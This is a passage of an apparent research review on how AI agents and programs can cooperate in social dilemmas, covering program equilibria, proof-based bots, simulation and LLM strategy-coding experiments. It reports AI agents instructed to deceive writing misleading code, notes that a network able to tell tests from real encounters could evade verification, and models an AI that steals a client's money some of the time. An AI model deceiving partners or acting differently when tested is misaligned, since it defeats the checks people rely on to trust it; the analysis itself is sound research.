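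An example in the running game shows how this leads to cooperation. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that it and its partner are both cooperative types, who cooperate 90% of the time, or both selfish types, who cooperate 10% of the time. If it supposes that it will cooperate, the chance that both are cooperative types rises to 90%. The chance that its partner cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it supposes that it will defect, the chance that its partner cooperates is 18%. It therefore expects 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 points from cooperating and 3 × 0.18 + 1 = 1.54 from defecting. An agent that left its own behaviour out of its beliefs would put its partner's chance of cooperating at 50% either way, and would defect.

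The agent cooperates here because it is unsure what type it is. If it already knew that both players were cooperative types, it would learn nothing more about its partner from its own choice. The partner would cooperate 90% of the time regardless, and the agent would earn 1 point more by defecting. An agent randomly sampled from the same language model as its partner could therefore lose its reason to cooperate by learning more about itself. This problem doesn't arise for exact copies of a deterministic program, because their choices match however much each knows about itself.

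Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect some similarity to each other from the start. AI agents may come from the same base model, or may separately arrive at the same solution to a task. A universe with two similar agents also has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that favours simple explanations will consider it more likely.

Embedded agents provably come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, provided that the true universe is among those they consider. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is linked to that of others. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what would happen if it defected. It could go on believing that its partner would defect too,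 even if the partner would have kept cooperating.

Some experiments suggest that real models can behave like these agents. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models consistently reach stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents infer similarity either from a full record of their dealings with each other or from how each played against the same third parties. The second case is stronger evidence that similarity drives the cooperation, because partners who have never met have no past favours to return. Both kinds of record are better evidence of similarity than a bare percentage, since they show what the partner did.

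Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents trained against a varied set of partners learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They connect this result to the same equilibrium concept. The result is less informative about copies, because repetition already gives selfish players a reason to cooperate.

The planning agents and Kimi reached opposite results largely because they learned in different ways. A planning agent supposes that it will take an action and predicts what else will happen, including what a similar partner will do. Kimi's training strengthened whichever answers had scored best against the other samples. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) describe the main current way of building language-model agents as closer to Kimi's. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use it only as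 the starting point for reinforcement learning on past rewards.

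## Can programs cooperate by reading each other's code?

An agent that judges its partner by a similarity score or a record of past play can be wrong about what the partner will do next. Source code is better evidence, because it determines the partner's behaviour. But that behaviour can be hard to predict if the partner is also reading code, because each program's choice can then depend on the other's code.

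Game theorists model this situation as a *program game*. Each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the source code of the others and then outputs an action in the underlying game, possibly at random. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

### Cooperating only with an identical program

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with showing that programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they read each other's code. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) later presented the same solution and proved general theorems about it. Tennenholtz also introduced the term "program equilibrium".

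All four used a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players in the running game submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. Neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's CliqueBot would detect the difference and defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1.

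As with similarity thresholds, causal decision theorists can accept this reasoning, because a player's choice of program causes the other program to cooperate or defect. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to submit the same program.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players can achieve it by randomising independently. The theorem covers only programs that always finish running.

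The proof extends the CliqueBot idea. Suppose the players want the lopsided outcome in which player 1 defects half the time and player 2 always cooperates, for average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. Both submit the same program, which checks whether the other player's program is identical. If it is, the program tosses a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting when playing for player 1, and cooperates when playing for player 2. Otherwise it defects. Player 2 has no reason to submit a different program, because it would then get at most 1.

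In other games, the shared text assigns each player a part in the agreed outcome. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to its minimax value. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minimax value. With two players, for instance, either could submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays a strategy that guarantees that value.

Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this one holds even if the players meet only once. But they still have to settle on one of many equilibria, and now also on the exact text of their programs.

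Changing a single character can stop two CliqueBots from cooperating. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of one player adding a comment to its CliqueBot. The comment doesn't affect what the program does, but the two programs no longer match, so both defect. The same happens if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to write the list in advance.

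### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. If each program simply runs the other to find out what it does, neither finishes, so Barasz and colleagues use mathematical proof instead.

The main program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any program as a number, which turns claims about what programs do into claims about arithmetic.

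FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because a short proof shows that CooperateBot will cooperate. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot, which always defects, will cooperate, so it defects. Under the same assumption, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Barasz and colleagues prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. They credit the result to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

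Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb showed that if a system such as PA proves a statement of this form, it also proves P. This may be surprising, because one might expect PA to prove the statement for every P, since it looks like a modest expression of trust in the system's own proofs.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

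1. The first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, so if B is provable, A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
2. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. PA can carry out the first three steps itself, since they require only the programs' definitions and elementary logic. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
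5. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The parallel argument for defection fails. A FairBot defects only if there is no proof of cooperation. To get from "PA proves that both defect" to "both defect", PA would have to prove that it has no proof that they cooperate. That would require PA to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do if it is consistent.

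Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress of programs reasoning about programs. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose S is provable. Then PA can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is just a calculation. Combining S with this fact gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and the programs respond to that proof by cooperating. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what S means, so the argument has proved S. S is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

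Mutual FairBot is a program equilibrium because FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate. An opponent can therefore get a payoff of 3 by cooperating in a way that FairBot can prove, and at most 1 otherwise. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other, and so do many that use different axioms.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot when it could safely get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

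For the second test, PrudentBot needs a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so PA alone cannot prove that FairBot's search will fail. If PrudentBot used only PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against other PrudentBots.

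The table shows what the row program earns against each column program in the running game.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Defecting against a program that always cooperates can protect cooperation in a population. Critch and colleagues point out that PrudentBots could drive out CooperateBots, making it harder for DefectBots to survive. FairBots let CooperateBots flourish, so any exploiter that arrives later can take advantage of them.

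Programs with different designs can also cooperate. Oesterheld proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and two other programs all cooperate with one another, if PrudentBot's second test allows the opponent a small chance of cooperating with DefectBot. One of the four relies on running its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two owners can therefore choose different methods and still cooperate, which they couldn't do with CliqueBot.

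### Programs with limited proofs

FairBot as described isn't quite a program, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs, and no general method can determine whether a proof exists. Critch studies a version that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters and defects if it finds none.

The limit on proof length matters even in easy cases. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program searches for a proof that DefectBot will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it finds none, even though DefectBot will obviously defect. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

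Two limited FairBots cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough. The infinite regress seems to be an obstacle, since a proof about a proof about a proof would soon exceed any limit. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try the problem, himself included, got it wrong at first.

Critch proves this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. If PA can show, for every *k* at once, that a proof of cooperation within *k* characters would lead to cooperation, then a single proof shows that the programs cooperate for every *k* above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular *k* only requires writing out the number, which takes about as many characters as *k* has digits. For large *k*, the whole proof therefore fits within *k* characters.

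How large *k* must be is still unknown. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. The theorem guarantees that some limit is long enough but doesn't specify one that a programmer could use.

Another concern is search time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof if a program tries every possible text. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can search in any order. If both try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works well when the designers expected their programs to meet, but a program facing unfamiliar code would still need a good way to search.

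### Friendly programs that defect

Critch and colleagues also study CUPOD, which reverses FairBot's default by cooperating *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot. CUPOD also never exploits its opponent, since it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect.

The reasoning is the same as for FairBot, with cooperation and defection swapped. A short proof that both CUPODs defect would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. In both pairings, the programs take the action that requires a proof because a proof that they will take it makes them take it, which isn't true of the default action.

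Expert intuition is poor here too. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two limited FairBots would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted defection.

Critch and colleagues also warn that two human organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they open their internal rules to each other, each may find reason to expect the other to defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues advise such organisations to adopt a FairBot-like policy before becoming transparent.

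Other programs look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates with FairBot and with another CIMCIC, even though two CIMCICs seem likely to get stuck in a standoff.

DIMCID is the reverse and defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that DIMCID defects against every opponent if its limit is large enough. This corrects Critch and colleagues, who stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot.

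In logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is automatically true if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the conditional, and DIMCID would respond by defecting. Again, a proof of the action would bring about the action, and Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so DIMCID always defects, just like DefectBot, even if its designer meant it to defend itself only against exploiters.

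### Checking the theory by computer

If specialists can make mistakes about programs of five or six lines, it makes sense to have a computer check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues did this in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Berns had already formalised the programs of Barasz and colleagues in Lean, but without limits on proof length.

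The project settled a pairing that Critch and colleagues had left open, FairBot against CUPOD. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into CUPOD. If the swap also turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length, the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot is unexploitable, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the running game, FairBot gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

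Critch and colleagues had considered this argument and rejected it, because an ordinary proof system doesn't treat the two words symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues built one that does, by leaving open which action the number 0 stands for and which the number 1. Their result holds for that system and could in principle differ in another.

Their results for PrudentBot are less encouraging. A version with limited proofs exists, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with FairBot or even with itself. An opponent passes PrudentBot's second test only if PrudentBot can prove, within its own limit, that the opponent's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. Whether such a proof can be short enough is an unsolved problem in logic. If it can't, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it on, including itself. The original PrudentBot avoided the problem by using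 stronger axioms for the second test. A limited version would probably need to allow longer proofs for that test.

Duclaux and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate competition among eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The population reached full cooperation from every random starting mixture they tried, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. In most runs, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a simple reciprocating program. This supports the view that FairBots can sustain cooperation in a mixed population, but the simulation included only eight hand-picked programs, and no new ones could evolve.

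### What if the program is a neural network?

All these proofs are about short programs with a clear structure, but a modern AI agent's behaviour comes from a neural network with billions of parameters. Cooper and colleagues object that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. If FairBot couldn't find a proof that the network would cooperate, it would defect, even if the network would in fact have cooperated.

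Critch and colleagues argue that FairBot's strictness gives owners a reason to submit programs that others can analyse, because FairBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify. This incentive helps only if owners can build capable agents that are also easy to analyse.

Critch and colleagues also show that programs can cooperate without being certain that the other will. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. Two such programs both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 80% if *q* is 0.9. Each program can act randomly, but it still needs a proof about the other's probabilities. Critch and colleagues suggest that the results may extend to reasoners that don't use formal logic, as long as they can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about how they do so,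 but this has not been proved for any learning system.

Levine describes an alternative called logical induction, in which a program assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. An agent could use it to become gradually more confident that its partner will cooperate. Logical induction addresses what an agent should believe before it has a proof, but Levine doesn't offer a version of the FairBot theorem for agents that use it.

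Another response is to ask how much agents need to know about each other. Duclaux and colleagues tested this by giving each program only the probabilities that it faced each of the eight programs. A program cooperated if enough of the probability fell on opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed.

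When programs required an 80% probability of facing such an opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. When they required only 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and when they required certainty, only full transparency worked. These thresholds apply to eight toy programs, but they suggest that cooperation can survive well below full transparency and then collapse abruptly when transparency falls slightly further.

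Agents also need information about each other that is hard to fake. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the program game adds nothing to the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. Testing a neural network on sample cases doesn't rule out such a swap if the network can distinguish a test from a real encounter. The same problem arises for simple code if an owner can publish one program and run another.

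### Language models as readers and authors

A language model can write a short program to play a game on its behalf, and other agents can inspect that program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs.

To test how well models read code, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. Given only the code, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a random string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name. Some other models depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Prompting Mistral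 Small to reason this way raised its accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. All the models were less accurate on strategies with random elements.

Such accuracy might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent in the running game cooperates whenever it judges that the other program will, and is equally accurate about cooperators and defectors. The agent then matches the other program's choice with a probability equal to its accuracy, so the other program does better by cooperating if that accuracy is above two-thirds. At 84%, the other program earns 2.52 points on average by cooperating and 1.48 by defecting.

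Accuracy in practice would probably be lower than on the benchmark. An opponent who gains from being misread would write code that is easy to misread, whereas the library's programs weren't written to fool anyone. It is also easier to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator than how it treats a program that is reading its code.

To study how models write such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents based on the open model Kimi K2 submit Python programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each match, the agents saw the results and their opponent's code, and could rewrite their own programs. Each run had ten matches, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. A second set of experiments used the Coin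 Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they did not earn much more than the agents they faced. The researchers then simulated competition between cooperative agents, deceptive agents and plain payoff maximisers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting point.

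Programs that inspected the opponent's code were most common in the first match and then became much rarer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to short programs that resembled tit for tat and responded to the opponent's past moves. The agents still read each other's code between matches and used it when writing their next programs. A judge model found no reaction to the opponent's previous code in only 9.9% of later programs.

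The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can write and revise strategic code, but weak evidence that they find program equilibria. The agents played ten rounds per match and ten matches per run, so they could reward and punish each other without reading each other's code. A more direct test would be a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation can be stable only if programs respond to each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study by Hutter in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not reach cooperative equilibria.

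Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also left out formal proofs, and said it was an open question whether code written by language models could meet machine-checked standards. The Lean project gives some reason for optimism, because AI agents wrote most of its proofs about how particular programs behave. But those programs were written in a language that researchers had designed for the purpose. It would be much harder to prove anything about ordinary Python written by an agent that isn't trying to be understood.

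## What changes when agents can run simulations of each other?

A program that looks for proofs can't prove anything useful about an opponent it can't analyse, such as a large neural network. It could still run the opponent to see what the opponent does, and then copy it. But two programs that both do this never finish, because each keeps running the other.

### Cooperating at random to end the chain

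In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple fix called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, this program cooperates without examining its opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's resulting action.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε set at 1%. The first program will probably run the second, which will probably run the first, and so on. But each program in the chain has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain is certain to end eventually. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it ran, so both players always cooperate. Each decision takes 1/ε program calls on average, which is 100 in this case.

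To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that defects with probability *q*. The other player's ε-grounded FairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. In the running game, a player gains 1 point by defecting and loses 3 when the other defects, so the player who switched expects

3 + *q* − 3(1 − ε)*q*.

This is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, or equivalently ε ≤ 2/3.

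A smaller ε gives better protection against programs that always defect, but decisions take longer. At 50%, a decision needs only two calls on average, but a program that always defects gets 2.5 points, compared with 1.03 at 1%. In Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld agreed with the interviewer that the long chain of calls is somewhat wasteful. He suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without making the calls.

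The program resembles tit for tat, with the random cooperation taking the place of the first round. Oesterheld shows that the same construction works for other two-player games. It starts with any strategy for the repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move. With probability ε, the program plays that strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. The program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

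Simulation-based programs can also cooperate with proof-based ones. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It can easily find one against the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates at random or copies CIMCIC's action. Oesterheld found that the ε-grounded FairBot is also compatible with FairBot and PrudentBot.

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded version cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely exploit them. Oesterheld told Filan that this may not be a mistake against a sophisticated opponent, who might pick its program at random from a list. The first program on the list always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. The second program would punish anyone who exploits the first. In a tournament full of hastily written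 programs, though, Oesterheld would mostly try to exploit the naive cooperators.

### Why three players are harder

The ε-grounded FairBot simulates one opponent. If a three-player version simulates both of the others, each simulation can start two more, so at an ε of 1% the expected number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. Cooper and colleagues show that the process then finishes with a probability of at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1%, and otherwise runs forever.

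Running one randomly chosen opponent is enough in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can punish everyone by defecting, so it doesn't need to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give an example where it does:

- Players 2 and 3 each choose between cooperating, which gives all three players 3 points, and defecting, which gives only the defector 8.
- Player 1 can do nothing, or it can move 3 points from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round.

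If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11. Player 3 can respond by defecting too, but that only brings player 2 down to 8, which is still more than 6. To deter player 2, player 1 must also take 3 points from it, leaving it with 5. If player 1 runs only player 3's program and sees it defect, it cannot tell whether player 3 defected first or is punishing player 2, and a wrong guess rewards the player that defected first.

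Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. All the programs get the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count is its depth. At depth 0, the program acts immediately. At any greater depth, it first runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened versions of the list.

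For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the list begin 0.72, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so the depth is 2. The program first runs everyone on the list that starts at 0.04, where the depth is 0 and they act immediately. It next runs everyone on the list that starts at 0.35, where the depth is 1 and they can see what happened at depth 0. It then chooses after seeing both rounds. Every simulation ends because it starts at a lower depth than the program that ran it.

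In effect, the programs simulate a repeated game in which only the last round determines the payoffs. A simulated program can't tell how many rounds will follow, just as a player in a repeated game doesn't know when the game will end. The programs can therefore use strategies that the ε-grounded FairBot can't, such as grim trigger, which depends on the whole history.

In the three-player example, players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects, then defect from then on. Player 1 takes points from whoever defected first. If player 2 defects, the round is real with probability ε, in which case player 2 gains 5 points. Otherwise a later round is real, and player 2 gets 5 points instead of 6. Player 2 doesn't benefit on average from defecting if 5ε ≤ 1 − ε, that is, if ε is at most 1/6.

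Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that these programs can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. This result is nearly as strong as Tennenholtz's for programs that compare text, and it doesn't depend on how anyone writes their code.

The number of simulations still grows quickly. A program at depth 10 in a three-player game would set off about a million program runs, but only 30 of them are distinct. If the program stores and reuses each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

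The need for coordination is a more serious drawback. The match with a repeated game requires all players to use the same random numbers and the same ε. If they choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, but the theorem no longer covers what they will do. The programs behind the folk theorem also punish any player who uses private random numbers, because the other players can't predict choices based on those numbers. Oesterheld admitted to Filan that this is awkward in a game where, for instance, a player has to choose a password.

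### What fails without shared random numbers

If each program has its own list of random numbers, each one simulates a different repeated game. One program's simulation may include a defection and its punishment, while another's includes only cooperation, so their actions in the real game may not be coordinated.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to share. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third one does. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, so the other two pirates can hold a defector to 9 only if both hire lawyers in the same real game.

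Pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting three-quarters of the time. It bases the choice on a random number so far down the list that the number stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both opponents hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they defect as punishment instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Either way, it gets more than the 10 it would get by cooperating.

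Cooper and colleagues prove that no other program of this general kind can solve the problem if it uses its opponents' code only by running it and doesn't punish by failing to finish. The proof is based on how deep each program's simulations go. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least three-quarters of the time, and suppose it defects at depth *t* or more. Pirate 2 can detect this only from depth *t* + 1 or more, so for lawyers to deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must reach that depth at least three-quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could also defect at those depths. Deterring that would require pirate 1 to reach depth *t* + 2 at least three-quarters of the time, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

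Full cooperation among the pirates is individually rational, so programs that compare text can achieve it. Simulation without shared random numbers therefore can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem covers. This limitation disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the earlier three-player example. Each punishment then lowers the punished player's payoff by the same amount whether or not another player punishes at the same time, and cooperation is again an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

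### The trust game: paying to look

So far, every program could run the others for free. But in many dealings only one side can inspect the other, and inspection costs money. In the *trust game*, for example, Alice has $10, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money triples to $30, and Bob can return any part of it. A selfish Bob would return nothing, so Alice keeps her $10 and Bob gets nothing. Both would be better off if she sent the money and he returned half.

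*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens if Alice can pay to simulate Bob's program before she decides. It assumes that the simulation reveals exactly what the program will do, and that the program can't detect whether it is in a simulation.

Suppose for now that Bob's program returns either half or nothing, and that a simulation costs Alice *c* dollars. If she simulates, she sends the money only if she will get half back. If Bob always returned half, Alice could save *c* by trusting him without simulating, but Bob would then do better by returning nothing. Both therefore randomise in the cooperative equilibrium.

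- Let *d* be the probability that Bob's program returns nothing. Simulating saves Alice $10 in those cases and costs her *c* every time. She is willing to mix simulation with blind trust only if 10*d* = *c*, so *d* = *c*/10.
- Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates. Bob gets $15 by returning half. By returning nothing, he gets $30 if she trusts him blindly, so he expects 30(1 − *s*). He is indifferent only if *s* = 1/2.

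| Cost of simulating | Bob returns nothing | Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 5% | 50% | $14.25 | $15 |
| $1 | 10% | 50% | $13.50 | $15 |
| $2 | 20% | 50% | $12.00 | $15 |
| $3 | 30% | 50% | $10.50 | $15 |
| $4 | no cooperative equilibrium | never | $10 | $0 |

As the cost of simulation falls, Alice simulates at the same rate, but Bob cheats less often. Alice's rate has to keep Bob indifferent, and the cost doesn't affect Bob's payoff. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump, the simulating player's strategy stays constant as the cost changes, while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly.

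In the paper's own, higher-stakes example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000, and simulating the AI costs $7,000. In the cooperative equilibrium, the AI steals the money 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium in both examples. If Alice is sure that Bob will return nothing, she has no reason to pay for a simulation that would only confirm it. Like repetition, simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

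### Who gains from simulation

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation lowers the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle. This condition means that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action. The theorem also assumes that when the simulating player has several best responses, the choice among them never affects the other player's payoff.

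The trust game meets this condition when Bob can return only half or nothing, but not when he can return any amount. If he can choose any amount, he would commit to returning $10, or perhaps a cent more, just enough for Alice to send the money. She would gain almost nothing and couldn't recover even a small simulation cost. Simulation can show Alice that Bob will keep his word, but it gives her no bargaining power. She would do better if she could commit to rejecting any program that returned less than $15. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such threats by assuming that the simulating player always makes the best response to what it sees, and they acknowledge that this limits their results.

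In other games, simulation can hurt one player or both. If two players have directly opposed interests, it can help only the one who simulates. For example, if Alice wins by guessing Bob's number, Bob would prefer that she couldn't simulate him.

Simulation can even hurt the player who has the option to use it. Consider this game, in which Alice chooses the row and can simulate Bob, who chooses the column:

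| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so Alice chooses Down and gets 2. If Bob expects Alice to simulate him, he can commit to Right by submitting a program that chooses it. Alice's best response is then Up, which gives her 1 and Bob 2. Her ability to simulate Bob therefore helps him and leaves her worse off.

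Simulation hurts both players when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose Alice proposes a joint business to Bob, who would keep his profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. Without simulation, Alice has almost no chance of guessing the password and would risk jail by trying, so the business goes ahead and both profit. If Alice can easily simulate Bob, she could learn the password and steal the money. Bob foresees this and turns her down.

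It would therefore be useful to know in advance whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues show that this is easy in most small games. If no two payoffs are equal and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. In these games, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium. But a game with simulation can be as hard to solve as any other game if its payoffs follow special patterns. Deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the original ones is then co-NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large game.

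### When the simulated agent can toss a coin

The results on the trust game assume that Alice can predict even the random choices of Bob's program. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In their model, a simulation reveals the probabilities a program uses but not what it will do this time. If a program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, for example, simulating it doesn't help the opponent.

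This undoes the cooperation in the trust game, even if Bob can return only half or nothing. Suppose his program always returns half. If he switched to one that returns half 99% of the time, Alice would still send the money after simulating it. He can keep lowering the probability to two-thirds, where Alice expects to get exactly $10 back. The cost of the simulation doesn't affect her choice because she has already paid it. But she foresees that simulating Bob will never earn back its cost, so she doesn't do it. Blind trust isn't worthwhile either, so she keeps her money.

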